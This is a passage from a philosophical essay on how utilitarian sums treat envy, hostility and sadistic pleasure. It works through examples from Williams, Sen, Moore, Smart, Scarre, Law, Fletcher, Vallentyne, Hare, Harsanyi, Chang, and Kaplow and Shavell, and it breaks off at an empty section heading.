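In a society of 1,001 people with *a* at 0.002, this is −*X*, which reverses the ranking of outcomes. A good harvest that gives everybody 10 more units of direct welfare makes everybody worse off, since each person gains 10 units from their own food and loses 20 because the other 1,000 people are also eating better. A utilitarian would have to burn the surplus, and everyone in the society would prefer this.

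The result is different if people are hostile to one another's overall welfare. Write *U* for the total of everyone's overall welfare. Each person's overall welfare is their direct welfare minus *a* times the overall welfare of everybody else. Adding this up for all *N* people gives:

*U* = *X* − *a*(*N* − 1)*U*

*U* = *X* / (1 + *a*(*N* − 1))

The denominator is positive, so a higher *X* always means a higher *U* and the ranking is unchanged. In the same society, the harvest raises everyone's overall welfare by 3.33 units, because each person gains 10 directly and loses 6.67 by resenting the other thousand. Hostility of this kind shrinks a shared gain but can't eliminate it, because if nobody were better off overall, there would be nothing to resent. The rate *a* must be below 1, because otherwise the equations imply that a person's own good fortune makes them worse off.

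Real hostility probably takes both forms. A man who can't bear his neighbour's new car may hate it whether or not the neighbour enjoys driving it. Rawls discusses envy of goods such as income and opportunity, which people can compare without knowing how anyone feels. Both examples are closer to hostility towards direct welfare. A sadist wants the victim to feel miserable, all things considered, which is closer to hostility towards overall welfare.

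In either case, everyone has equal weight in the sum. Such a society may be miserable, and its members may agree to destroy their own harvest, but maximising the sum does not favour harming any particular person.

### Unpopular minorities

When people direct their hostility at a particular group, the weights are no longer equal. Suppose a town has a majority of 1,100 people and a minority of 100, and each person dislikes the other group's direct welfare at a rate of 0.001. Each majority member has a weight of 0.9 because 100 people are against them, while each minority member has a weight of −0.1 because 1,100 people are. Although the two groups hate each other equally, the total rises when a member of the minority suffers and falls when a member of the majority does.

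The sum can favour harming a minority even without sadism. Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, imagines a racial minority that does the other citizens no harm and perhaps a little good. The others are so prejudiced that they dislike seeing its members or even knowing they are there. Williams argues that if attempts to change these feelings would be slow and ineffective, the calculation might well favour removing the minority, especially if it is small and the prejudice is severe. These citizens want the minority gone and are willing to accept the suffering this causes, though they may not want anybody to suffer.

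A utilitarian sum is more likely to favour expelling a minority when the minority is small, because prejudiced people may be just as troubled by a few of its members as by many. Suppose that 10,000 citizens each lose 0.5 units of welfare from knowing that the minority is present, and that each member of the minority would lose 40 units if expelled. If the minority had 100 members, expulsion would deprive them of 4,000 units in total and spare the other citizens a loss of 5,000. If it had 200, its members would lose 8,000 units and the other citizens would still be spared only 5,000, so total welfare would be higher if the minority stayed.

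A utilitarian can question Williams's assumption that the prejudice will last. A campaign that takes twenty years to change people's minds may still be better than expulsion, since the expelled people and their children could suffer from it for much longer. The minority's safety then depends on whether such a campaign would work, which is odd when the minority has done nothing wrong.

The minority in this example costs the other citizens nothing. Hostility is more dangerous to people who also produce little, because it reduces the one term in the utilitarian sum that protects them. If *n* people gain *a* for every unit of welfare a person loses by dying, the earlier condition for removing someone who consumes *c*, produces *y* and has welfare u(*c*) becomes:

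(*c* − *y*) × u′(*c*) > (1 − *na*) × u(*c*)

The table shows how many hostile people are needed for this to hold when *a* is 0.001 and welfare is again ln(*c*/*c*₀), where *c*₀ is the consumption at which life is just worth living. Like the original condition, it leaves out grief and fear.

| Everyone's consumption | If the person produces nothing | If they produce what they consume | If they produce twice what they consume |
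|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × *c*₀ | 90 | 1,001 | 1,911 |
| 5 × *c*₀ | 379 | 1,001 | 1,622 |
| 20 × *c*₀ | 667 | 1,001 | 1,334 |

At three times *c*₀, the sum favours keeping alive a person who produces nothing if nobody is hostile to them, but 90 mildly hostile people are enough to reverse that result. A very productive person in the same society could have 1,900 such enemies and the sum would still favour keeping them alive. Output matters less as the society gets richer, but even at twenty times *c*₀, it takes twice as many enemies to reverse the result for the productive person as for the unproductive one.

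Killing would also have to be better than every alternative. If the hostile neighbours would be just as happy to see the person move to another town, their feelings support a move rather than killing. The numbers in the table therefore apply only when people want the person to lose the welfare of their remaining life, and no lesser harm would satisfy them with as little loss of total welfare.

### The book that Mr A would ban

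Someone might hope to avoid these results by no longer adding up people's gains and losses. Under the Pareto principle, in its simplest form, one outcome is better than another if everybody prefers it. This doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's loss, and it can't rank the arena as better, because the victim objects.

The Pareto principle also can't favour closing the arena if even one spectator would miss the games. It would favour a reform that freed a thousand slaves without harming anyone else, but not if a single neighbour preferred that they stay enslaved. The principle therefore protects victims from new cruelties that other people would enjoy, but doesn't support ending the cruelties they already suffer.

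Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, found a deeper problem. He starts from the idea that some choices belong to the individual. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer your walls white. His weak version of this liberal condition requires only that at least two people each have one personal matter on which their own preference decides which of two outcomes is better for society. He proved that if people may have any preferences at all, no rule for ranking outcomes can guarantee both this condition and the Pareto principle.

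The example of Mr A and Ms B, who have one book between them, shows why. Mr A would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather endure reading it himself than expose Ms B to it. Ms B would enjoy reading it, but she would be even more pleased if Mr A had to.

| | Mr A | Ms B |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Mr A reads it |
| Second | Mr A reads it | Ms B reads it |
| Worst | Ms B reads it | Nobody reads it |

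Mr A would rather nobody read a certain book than read it himself, while Ms B would rather read it than have nobody read it. If what each of them reads is their own business, then nobody reading the book is better than his reading it, and her reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both would rather he read it than she did, so by the Pareto principle his reading it is better than her reading it. These three judgments form a cycle, so whichever outcome we choose, another is ranked above it. If each exercises their right, Ms B reads the book and Mr A doesn't. As *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) notes, liberal rights such as the right to read a book others disapprove of can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another.

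Neither of them has to be malicious. Mr A may sincerely think the book would corrupt Ms B, and she may think it would do him good. The conflict comes from their interest in each other's reading, and it would disappear if each cared only about their own. Adding up their welfare resolves the cycle. If each person's best outcome is worth 2 units, the second-best 1 and the worst 0, the total is highest when the book goes to Mr A, who does not want to read it.

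They could also make a contract in which he agrees to read the book if she agrees not to. Both would prefer this to her reading it. But once she has given it up, he has every reason not to read it, so somebody would have to check that he does. The problem also does not depend on Sen's particular idea of freedom. According to *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom faces a version of the same paradox, and restricting the preferences people may have does not easily solve it.

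Mirrlees and Hammond both respond in their chapters of Sen and Williams's collection. Hammond warns that rights need careful definition. He borrows an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard in which a conformist wants to dress like a nonconformist, who wants to dress differently from the conformist. No society could give both a right to get what they want. Hammond suggests that people have a right to choose their own clothes, but no right to match or differ from what someone else wears. The rights of Mr A and Ms B pass this test, since each concerns only what that person reads.

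Mirrlees would give less weight to Mr A's feelings about Ms B's reading, because Mr A could easily pretend to be upset and because such feelings are worth discouraging. Mr A could also decide not to mind. But if he really can't help feeling sick, and nobody can keep her reading secret from him, Mirrlees thinks that Mr A is as much a consumer of her reading as she is, and that it would be better if she did not read the book.

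## Whether pleasure in another's suffering has value

The sum favoured the arena because it counted a spectator's enjoyment of the mauling like any other enjoyment. Bentham accepts that it should be counted this way in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He considers a man who acts from malice, envy or cruelty and enjoys the thought of his enemy's pain. Bentham calls this a "wretched pleasure" that may be faint or short and must be impure, meaning that pain is likely to follow it. But while it lasts, and before anything bad comes of it, he thinks it is as good as any other pleasure of the same intensity.

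People who disagree with Bentham may think the pleasure does not benefit the sadist at all. They can then still add up welfare, and need only a different account of what welfare is. If they think the pleasure benefits him without making the world any better, they have given up welfarism. If they think it makes the world better but can never justify the harm, so that the act is wrong even when its outcome is better, they have given up consequentialism.

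Suppose again that the victim loses 100 units and each spectator gets 0.1 units of pleasure. The table shows how the total depends on the value of that pleasure.

| Value of each unit of the crowd's pleasure | Spectators needed to outweigh the victim's loss | Total with 50,000 spectators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 2,001 | 2,400 |
| 0 | no number is enough | −100 |
| −1 | no number is enough | −5,100 |

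Bentham's value is 1. The total is −100 whether the spectators gain nothing or gain something that adds no value to the world. The difference would matter to a spectator's mother who wanted only what was good for her son, because she would have a reason to buy him a ticket if he benefited from the games. If the pleasure adds value but cannot justify the harm, the total may still be 4,900, but it no longer determines whether the games may go ahead.

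### A sadist with no victims

A sadist's pleasure usually comes with somebody's suffering, so it is hard to tell which of the two we object to. In his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, J. J. C. Smart (1973) separated them by imagining a universe whose only conscious being falsely believes that others are in terrible torment and takes great delight in it. Smart preferred this universe to an empty one, and to one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but is miserable about it, because the deluded sadist is happy and has nobody to hurt.

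The example also has no frightened bystanders or future victims, so anyone who still thinks this universe is worse than an empty one must object to the sadist's state of mind itself. If the objection is to his false belief rather than his delight, it applies equally to the miserable inhabitant, who has the same belief.

Smart admits that it is hard not to feel repugnance at the sadist, and he tries to explain why. If we had received an electric shock every time we tasted cheese as children, we would now find cheese disgusting, though there is nothing wrong with it. In our universe sadists always do harm, so we come to dislike sadism in the same way. He thinks the word "bad" adds to the confusion, because we use it both for things we dislike in themselves and for things we dislike for their results.

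Scarre (1996), in *Utilitarianism*, calls this a travesty and says that people condemn sadists because wanting others to suffer is deplorable in itself. Most people do think so, but that reaction is what Smart was trying to explain. Smart, in turn, describes how we might have come to feel this way if the feeling were mistaken, but does not show that it is mistaken.

Smart thought the question was not worth much argument, because in all actual cases there are enough other reasons to abhor sadism. Judging by the table, it can matter more than he allowed. Two people might agree about everything that happens in an arena with 50,000 spectators but value the crowd's pleasure differently, one at 1 and the other at 0. They would then disagree about whether the games raise the total, unless fear, violence in the streets and other side effects reduce it by at least 4,900 units.

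### Moore, Broad and Ross

Smart was replying to the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. In *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (Moore 1903), Moore imagines a universe of minds wholly and permanently occupied with cruelty, and judges it far worse than no universe at all. He anticipates the objection that we are really reacting to the victims' pain, and replies that, for the same amount of pain, the state of things is worse the more somebody delights in it. He also finds cruelty just as odious when the pain is imaginary.

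Moore doubts that an emotion has much value, good or bad, when it is completely separated from its object. He can still consider cruelty a great evil because he believes in organic unities, which are wholes whose value need not equal the sum of the values of their parts. Delight in a friend's failure is therefore bad even if it is as pleasant as delight in a friend's success, which is good. Smart complains that this principle destroys what is utilitarian in Moore's theory, because Moore can use it to reach any verdict a non-utilitarian does.

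C. D. Broad (1930) agreed with Moore about malice. He thought pleasure in another person's undeserved misfortune is bad because it is pleasant, and worse the more pleasant it is, even if we could be sure that the malicious person would never hurt anybody. W. D. Ross counted pleasure among four things that are good in themselves, along with virtue, knowledge and the allocation of pleasure to the virtuous. But he thought a pleasure might not be good if the person did not deserve it or if it came from a bad disposition, such as cruelty. In a later lecture, *The Nature of Goodness*, Ross distinguished what is "good through and through" from what is good on the whole because its good elements outweigh its bad ones. Someone who accepts this distinction could agree with Bentham that a cruel pleasure has something good in it and still call it bad on the whole.

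All three were judging how good a state of affairs is, so their view allows that the sadist himself is better off. Smart points out that Moore would agree that the deluded sadist is happy. A hedonist would welcome the prison governor's false reports of a hated prisoner's misery, but on Moore's view the public's enjoyment of them is as odious as if they were true.

If the crowd's pleasure has negative value, no crowd is large enough to justify harming the victim, but the victim's suffering can then seem unimportant. With a value of −1, the crowd's enjoyment lowers the total by 5,000 and the victim's loss lowers it by only 100. Mauling fifty people in secret would then be better than mauling one in a full arena, which seems absurd. Moore gives no figure, and the value of an organic unity need not change in proportion to the number of spectators. He could therefore say that the badness of the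 crowd's pleasure has an upper limit, but he would have to explain why the limit falls where it does.

### Pleasure in what deserves it

The American philosopher Fred Feldman showed in 2004 how a hedonist might deny that a sadist's pleasure makes his own life better. Law (2008) explains in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!* that Feldman treats pleasure as an attitude of being pleased about something, and adjusts its value according to how much that thing deserves to please anyone. On this theory, a man whose pleasures came from obscene sexual activities in a pigsty would have a poor life even if he enjoyed every minute of it. Feldman argued only that hedonism can take this form, not that the theory is true.

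If a mauling doesn't deserve to please anyone, the adjustment can reduce the value of each spectator's pleasure to zero. A harsher adjustment could make it negative, so that spectators would harm themselves by enjoying the show. But it is hard to decide what deserves to please people. Feldman suggests choosing assumptions that make the theory agree with our firmest judgments about which lives are good. This gives the right answer about the arena, but only because we had already judged that cruelty is bad to enjoy. The calculation adds nothing to that judgment. The same is true of the proposal to call a disabled person's marginal utility "high" because it matters more morally.

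### Scarre and Upton on self-respect

Scarre wanted a reason that does not depend on such assumptions. He gave one in *Utilitarianism and Self-Respect* (Scarre 1992) and returned to it in his book four years later. He argues that nobody can be happy without self-respect, and that people can respect themselves as human beings only if they respect humanity in others, because it is the same humanity. A spectator who enjoys the mauling treats the victim as an object of sport. If he thinks it proper to feed a human being to a lion, he must also accept that feeding him to the lion would not be very wrong. So he cannot consistently respect himself, and his pleasure does not make him happy. Scarre says the same of Smart's deluded sadist, and even of people who enjoy films of simulated cruelty.

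Scarre took his motto from the American writer James Baldwin, who wrote that "whoever debases others is debasing himself" and thought that the eyes of any Alabama sheriff proved it. But Scarre recognises that the sheriff is a problem for his view, because a racist sheriff respects himself for being white, and abusing black people may make him feel more special. A Roman citizen may likewise enjoy a slave's death partly because nobody is allowed to treat a citizen that way. Scarre replies that these men have never imagined other people's lives from the inside. He argues that if they did, they would find more rewarding relationships and a deeper kind of self-respect, so they are worse off than they realise.

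Law thinks this answers a different question. Even if the sheriff would be happier as a different sort of man, he may still gain something from his cruelty as the man he is. He may also be honest in business and good to his family, and Scarre gives no reason to think that the self-respect he gets from this is too weak to count.

Upton (2000), in *Scarre on Evil Pleasures*, turns the objection into a dilemma. Sadistic pleasure plausibly does some damage to self-respect, but partial damage only raises the number of spectators needed to outweigh the victim's loss. If it reduces each spectator's happiness by 0.04 units, each still gains 0.06, and the number needed rises from 1,001 to 1,667. Scarre needs the damage to be complete, and Upton argues that Scarre can establish this only by stipulating it, which utilitarianism gives him no reason to do.

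Scarre replied that it is not a mere stipulation. He argued that sadists implicitly insult their own human qualities when they enjoy the suffering of people who have essentially the same ones, and so cannot respect themselves as human beings. He also distinguished happiness from pleasure, so a demeaning pleasure can be real without adding to the sadist's happiness. He would extend the argument to people who enjoy hurting animals, because animals share our capacity to suffer.

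The distinction between happiness and pleasure is reasonable, since a person can have many pleasures and be unhappy. But it is hard to apply it only to cruel pleasures. If a man's lack of self-respect stops cruel pleasures from making him happier, it should also stop music or a good dinner from making him happier. A utilitarian would then have no reason to let a confirmed sadist enjoy anything, unless it relieved his suffering or helped others. If only his cruel pleasures fail to count, Scarre needs a further reason to single them out, and Upton's objection applies again.

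Even if the argument succeeds, it protects only some victims. Scarre imagines killing a prisoner, Green, so that surgeons can give his kidneys to a scientist and a composer. The surgeons may act out of respect for human life, and Scarre concedes that an appeal to their self-respect is much less persuasive here. His argument would protect the Christian in the arena better than Richard Parker in the lifeboat, whose killers wanted to survive and took no pleasure in his death.

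### The sadist who missed the torture

Law's own test for whether a pleasure benefits someone is to compare two people whose lives are identical except that one of them has it. If one of them gets a moment's pleasure from throwing a screwed-up piece of paper into a bin, that person is very slightly better off, even though a life spent doing this would not be a good one. Law thinks that Feldman's theory, and similar views on which only worthwhile enjoyments benefit us, become less plausible once we separate what adds to a life from whether the whole life is good.

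He then imagines three people near a public torture. A good person sees it and feels sick. A sadist sees it and enjoys it, while another sadist, who would have enjoyed it just as much, walks past without noticing. Law grants that the good person is the best off in the long run, because a kind character opens up many other sources of happiness. But the sadist who walked past seems to be the worst off of the three, because he missed the pleasure and has the same bad character as the one who watched.

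Someone might object that watching made the other sadist's character worse, so Law supposes that both men are so hardened that one more torture makes no difference. The same supposition weakens Scarre's argument, since a man who goes to the arena every week may have no self-respect left to lose. Law also doubts that guilt and self-disgust outweigh the pleasure for every sadist, and points out that a pleasure can be good for someone even when its bad consequences outweigh it.

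In *No, It Isn't*, Playford (2018) objects that Law judges pleasure in isolation from what produces it. Playford thinks our capacity for pleasure works properly when it responds to good things and malfunctions when it responds to torture. This explains why we think it better to give to charity cheerfully, and why someone who has to kill a badly injured animal should not enjoy it. Playford concludes that evil pleasure is not good for us.

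But a malfunction need not be bad for the person who has it. If a fault in a man's sense of taste made stale bread delicious, he would enjoy his dinner more. The charity and the injured animal are examples of how people ought to feel, so they give less support to the claim that cruel pleasure does the sadist no good than to the claim that it makes the world no better. Playford also assumes that the victim's pain will always outweigh the sadists' pleasure, but in the table this is true only when the crowd is small.

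### The superhero and the dentist

Law thinks the sadist really does benefit, and that this is a problem for utilitarians. He imagines two worlds in which a superhero causes criminals only as much suffering as he must. The worlds are identical except that the superhero enjoys it in one of them. A utilitarian has to prefer that world because it contains more welfare, which Law finds counterintuitive. He makes the same point about a gang rape. The victim's suffering outweighs the rapists' pleasure, but each additional rapist's pleasure moves the total slightly in favour of the crime, whereas most people think each additional man makes it worse.

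The size of the crowd is therefore a side issue for Law. He accepts that the usual examples are too contrived to show that utilitarianism often recommends torture. He objects to utilitarians counting even one sadist's pleasure as good, whatever the final total.

Fletcher (2008), in *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism*, describes a very similar case and has the opposite reaction. A dentist pulls a patient's tooth to prevent future toothache. The dentist secretly enjoys the patient's pain but causes as little of it as possible, so the patient suffers just as much as with an ordinary dentist. Fletcher thinks it is not counterintuitive to say that this dentist's pleasure has some value. The dentist and the superhero both enjoy pain that they had to cause, and neither causes more pain because they enjoy it. People may react differently to the two cases because the patient benefits from the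 treatment, while the criminal does not benefit from being hurt.

Fletcher thinks that in more familiar cases we mistake other objections to torture for objections to the torturer's pleasure. Torture is wrong, the pain is unnecessary, and we dislike the kind of person who enjoys it. To avoid this mistake, he compares two cases in which one person tortures another and the victim suffers 100 units of pain. In one the torturer feels nothing, and in the other he gets 50 units of pleasure that the victim cannot detect. The act and the pain are the same in both, so only the pleasure can make one outcome better than the other.

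This comparison is fairer than comparing torture with a game of football, but it does not refute Moore, who had already kept the pain constant and still thought that more delight made things worse. Fletcher claims only that at least some malicious pleasures have value, and he accepts that many people will still prefer the ordinary dentist. If he is right about the dentist, we cannot give every malicious pleasure a value of zero or less, but we need not give a value of 1 to pleasure in the arena, where the pain serves no purpose.

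### Value that does not justify harm

Fletcher also points out that hedonism is a theory of what is good, and by itself implies nothing about which acts are right. A hedonist could combine it with Nozick's view that people have rights which others may not violate, even to produce better results. The games would then be wrong even though the arena's total is 4,900.

Rights of this kind offer little protection when nobody attacks the victim. If a hated patient has no right to a scarce medicine, counting other people's hostility could still favour giving the medicine to a stranger who would gain less from it.

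Another approach separates the standard for judging outcomes from the method people use to make decisions. Powers (1994), in *Repugnant Desires and the Two-Tier Conception of Utility*, discussed the problem in a critique of James Griffin's book *Well-Being* (1986). Powers notes that if welfare is pleasure or satisfied desire, then vile pleasures and satisfied vile desires also increase it. Griffin (1994), in *The Distinction Between Criterion and Decision Procedure*, replied that the problem also affects theories that count several kinds of good, if pleasure or happiness is one of them, and can affect theories that are not utilitarian.

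A utilitarian who uses the distinction in Griffin's title can count the sadist's pleasure in the criterion, which determines which outcome is best, and leave it out of the procedure that officials follow. The reason would be that officials who weigh cruel pleasures are likely to make bad decisions. R. M. Hare's two-level theory has a similar structure. An official following such a procedure would ban the games without counting the spectators. But 1,001 spectators would still make the games better by the criterion, so the ban might produce the worse outcome. The approach gives officials a reason never to act on a justification for the games, but it does not show that none could exist.

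Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, changes the criterion for permissible acts instead. He calls welfare from suspect sources such as malice "unauthorized" and argues that utilitarians should neither ignore it nor take it at face value. In his example, Robert can play either disco or opera for Maria. Robert likes both equally, but Maria dislikes opera, and he gets an additional 60 units of welfare from making her listen to something she dislikes.

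| | Robert's welfare | Maria's welfare | Total | Total without unauthorized welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disco | 60 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Opera | 120 | 0 | 120 | 60 |

If all welfare counts, the two options are equally good. Vallentyne thinks playing opera is still wrong, because it makes Maria worse off than disco, which would be best if Robert's malice did not count. But suppose Maria also has a meddlesome wish for Robert to hear opera, and satisfying it would raise her welfare under opera to 70. Opera would then be better for both of them, so it seems pointless to favour disco, as we still would if we ignored the suspect welfare.

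So Vallentyne first asks which options would be permissible if suspect welfare did not count. An option is wrong if it leaves anyone worse off than they would be under every one of those options. If the option with the highest total welfare, including suspect welfare, passes this test, a utilitarian should choose it. Vallentyne does not fully defend his starting assumptions, but suggests that respecting people means taking account of whatever matters to them without sacrificing anyone to other people's unreasonable interests.

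Under this rule, no number of spectators can justify the mauling, because the victim would be better off if the spectators' cruel pleasure did not count. The hated patient gets the medicine for the same reason. The rule gives a stranger result when Fletcher's two dentists are both available and do equally good work. The patient suffers the same amount whichever dentist pulls the tooth, so the sadist's pleasure counts, and a hospital that follows Vallentyne's rule should choose the sadist.

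## The case for counting every preference

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought utilitarians needed no special rule like Vallentyne's for cruel pleasures. In "Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism", a 1976 essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he weighs the desires of sadists and Nazis by their intensity, like anyone else's, and argues that those desires will still be outweighed.

### Hare's fanatic and his sadist

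Hare starts from the premise that anyone who judges that something ought to happen is prescribing it for every situation exactly like this one, whichever position they might occupy in it. They therefore have to ask what they would want in the place of each person affected, with that person's desires instead of their own. Hare borrows the American philosopher C. I. Lewis's image of one person occupying all the positions in turn, in random order. Someone who had to live as both torturer and victim would care about the torturer's pleasure and the victim's pain in proportion to how strong each was.

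Hare had long struggled with the fanatic, who would pursue an ideal however much it harmed himself or others. His 1976 essay also treats an ideal as one more desire, and it makes no difference who has it. A Nazi deciding what should happen to the Jews must set his ideals aside and count his wish to have no Jews around as the wish of one affected person. That wish prevails only if it is more intense than all the suffering that satisfying it would cause. Hare accepts that a desire this strong ought to be satisfied, but he thinks it obvious that no actual Nazi had one.

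The utilitarian sum goes against ordinary sadists for three reasons. The victim's suffering normally outweighs the sadist's pleasure, the sadist can often find a substitute pleasure or even a cure, and letting sadists have their way has enormous side effects. Like Harsanyi, Hare counts only the desires people would have if they were fully informed and clear-headed, but he does not rely on this restriction to exclude sadists.

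### Two levels of moral thinking

Hare's concession about the fanatic sounds monstrous, and he explains why by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. Level-1 principles are for daily life, where people are often in a hurry and know little. They must be simple enough to teach, and people who have learned them properly feel great repugnance at breaking them. Level-2 thinking is done in "a cool hour", with full knowledge of the facts. It works out what would be right in one particular case, and its answers can be as specific as necessary.

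Hare imagines an archangel who can do level-2 thinking perfectly and is raising ordinary human children. He would teach them firm general principles rather than have them calculate on every occasion, because they would lack the time and information and would deceive themselves in their own favour. He would also teach them as much level-2 thinking as they could manage, for use when principles conflict, when a case is very unusual, or when the principles need revising. In choosing the principles, he would weight each possible case by its probability.

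Suppose an official will receive 1,000 proposals to harm an unpopular group. One would raise total welfare by 4,900 units, like the games with 50,000 spectators, and each of the others would lower it by 100. If the official weighs each proposal, he may approve the exceptional one but also wrongly approve one in twenty of the rest. Those mistakes would lower the total by about 5,000 units, so he would do better to refuse every proposal. The archangel would therefore teach officials to refuse. But if two of the 1,000 proposals would each raise the total by 4,900 units, weighing each proposal would do better than refusing them all, even with the same rate of error.

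This is why Hare gives our intuitions no authority in fantastic cases. Our horror at giving the Nazi what he wants comes from a principle that suits the world we live in. A critic who imagines a world where the Nazi's desire outweighs everyone else's will still feel that horror, but the principle behind it was not meant for such a world. Hare calls this kind of argument "the commonest trick" of utilitarianism's opponents. In Hare's terms, an official who refused the Nazi in that world would be doing what a good person does, though the act would be wrong.

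### What a crowd does to the three reasons

Hare's sadist is one man with one victim, but Harsanyi (1988), in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences*, considered a case with many Nazis and few Jews. He objected that if the ratio is high enough, the policy that maximises total welfare is to kill all the Jews. His own version of utilitarianism excluded malevolent preferences. The legal scholar Howard Chang describes the exchange in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* and reads Hare as replying that the necessary ratio would border on fantasy. Hare added that in all actual cases it is better to push institutions towards the abandonment of harmful pleasures and to hope that people will change.

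Hare's confidence seems justified in the case of Nazi Germany, even without counting fear and grief. In 1933 the country had about 130 other inhabitants for each Jewish one. If a murdered person loses 40 good years, the sum favours the murder only if those 130 people gain, on average, more than the equivalent of nearly four months of good life. Few people can have hated their neighbours enough to gain that much from their deaths, and many did not hate them at all. But Chang points out that the ratio is easier to reach when there are very few victims. If all 65 million people in the country hated a single man, his death would need to give each of them the equivalent of only about 20 seconds of good life.

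Of Hare's three reasons, the first is therefore the one that weakens most when many people are hostile. A lone sadist has to gain more than the victim loses for the harm to increase total utility. If there are *n* hostile people and each gets *a* units of satisfaction per unit the victim loses, *a* needs to be only just above 1/*n*.

Substitutes, such as the chariot race, help more. The table shows how many spectators it takes to match the victim's loss when *a* is 0.001.

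| Share of the cruel pleasure that a substitute provides | Spectators needed to match the victim's loss |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Half | 2,000 |
| 90 per cent | 10,000 |
| 99 per cent | 100,000 |

A good substitute makes the necessary crowd much larger, but unless it is perfect, some crowd is still large enough.

Side effects can provide a stronger argument than this, because some of them grow with the crowd. Suppose a victim loses 100 units and each spectator gains 0.1. If watching makes spectators behave worse afterwards, and this harms other people by more than 0.1 units per spectator on average, then every additional spectator lowers the total, and no crowd could be large enough to justify the games. The argument fails if people want the victim to suffer but never hear about it, because an event they don't know about cannot make them behave worse.

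Chang also gives the realistic examples of racial segregation, restrictions on immigration and laws against homosexuals. Suppose that a town excludes a minority of 1,000 people from a park. Each of them loses 5 units, and everyone else together gains 4,500 units from less crowding, so the exclusion lowers the total by 500. If 100,000 people also gain 0.01 units each from knowing that the minority is not there, the exclusion instead raises the total by 500. Nobody in this town has an intense desire, and a case like this could easily occur.

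### Whether the two levels hold together

Chang objects that Hare shows only that our intuitions could mislead us in fantastic cases, not that they do. Someone might think about the Nazi at leisure, with all the facts, and still conclude that his satisfaction should not count. Giving equal weight to everyone's interests need not mean considering only how strong a desire is, regardless of what it is for.

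Hare would say that it does mean this, because anyone who imagines being the sadist must imagine wanting what he wants. But this step may not be required. Baron (2023), in *Richard M. Hare*, describes a fanatic who wants heretics burned and insists that he should burn too if he turns out to be one. Someone can reasonably support compulsory vaccination while knowing that they might be one of the few it harms, because the benefits to everyone else outweigh the risk. The fanatic can cite no such benefits. Hare thinks the fanatic has failed to imagine the heretic's position vividly enough. Baron replies that the fanatic could disregard what he would want as a heretic, and that some committed racists may think this way.

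This gap does not change the sum, but it weakens Hare's claim that anyone who reasons properly about morality must arrive at that sum. It also means that if the fanatic can imagine being the heretic and still disregard the heretic's wish to live, a kinder person can imagine being the sadist and still disregard the sadist's wish to torture.

Bernard Williams doubted that anyone can combine both levels of thinking. At level 1, an official thinks persecution is horrible because of what it does to the victims. At level 2, he regards his own horror as a device that usually raises the total. Williams thought it is hard to keep such a conviction while seeing it this way. One solution is for a few people to calculate while the rest simply feel horror. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. The archangel and his children rather resemble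 this arrangement, though Hare wants the children to learn level-2 thinking as far as they can.

Another solution is for each person to do the two kinds of thinking at different times. Hare thinks good people can do this, though he admits the results will be untidy. A man might know that letting down his closest friend would be right on some strange occasion and still be unable to do it. This untidiness is useful when preferences are hostile. An official who keeps his horror of persecution will refuse it even when it would raise the total, but such cases should be rare, whereas an official who reasons his horror away may approve many persecutions that lower the total. A utilitarian therefore has a strong practical reason to hope that Williams is wrong about human psychology.

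Williams and Hare also disagreed about whether people should have to give up their deepest projects. Williams thought it absurd to ask a man to step aside from his project whenever the utilitarian sums go against it. Hare answered that by this standard Christian humility is absurd too, and complained that Williams used the word "integrity" for the self-centred pursuit of one's own projects. The example of the fanatic supports Hare's position, because the fanatic is as devoted to his project as anyone.

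### Kaplow and Shavell on making everyone worse off

Hare argues that counting hostile preferences does little harm. In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2003), the American law and economics scholars Kaplow and Shavell argue that social policies should be judged entirely by their effects on individuals' well-being. They argue that giving independent weight to fairness sometimes leaves everybody worse off, which is a reason to think that refusing to count hostile preferences can do harm.

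An example of Sen's, with invented figures, shows how this applies to sadism. Person 1 is poor and person 2 is rich. A government can tax person 2 to help person 1, or let person 1 torture person 2 for fun. Sen supposes that each person's welfare is the same either way. In the last row, the torture comes with a small added benefit for both people.

| | Person 1's welfare | Person 2's welfare | Total | Total without sadistic pleasure |
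|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither policy | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Tax | 6 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Torture | 6 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| Torture and a small benefit for both | 6.1 | 5.1 | 11.2 | 7.2 |

Sen used the example to argue that welfare is not all that matters, since the tax seems far better than the torture. But a government that ignores sadistic pleasure will also prefer the tax to the policy in the last row, which violates the Pareto principle because both people, including the victim, are better off under that policy. Kaplow and Shavell generalise the point to any method of judging policies that gives weight to something besides people's welfare. If the method ever ranks one outcome above another when everyone's welfare is the same in both, then everyone can be made slightly better off in the lower-ranked outcome without changing the ranking, and the method will favour an outcome that is worse for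 everyone.

The argument assumes that a very small benefit cannot make a very large difference to the ranking, which Chang rejects. He would give the Pareto principle priority whenever everyone agrees, and exclude objectionable preferences when they do not. The torture then ranks below the tax, but rises above it as soon as both people gain even slightly more from it. This jump is odd, but less so than telling the victim that she must accept an outcome she likes less for the sake of fairness to her. The jump never occurs in the arena, because the victim always objects. Kaplow and Shavell therefore have a good argument against discarding hostile preferences when everyone would be better off if they were counted, but it does not apply to the cases that most trouble utilitarians.

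For those cases they rely on the facts, as Hare does. They expect a sadist's gain to be smaller than everyone else's loss, and suggest that refusing to satisfy hostile preferences may change them and so raise welfare in the long run. Chang replies that genocide would still be wrong if the hatred could never change.

Kaplow and Shavell also count people's tastes for fairness. If 49,000 citizens disliked the games as much as each of the 50,000 spectators enjoyed them, their dislike would cancel the net gain of 4,900 units. But this protects the victim only when enough people disapprove. Chang objects that a utilitarian who counts such opinions becomes partly a "political pollster" who asks what other people believe instead of what is true.

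### Paying to destroy other people's money

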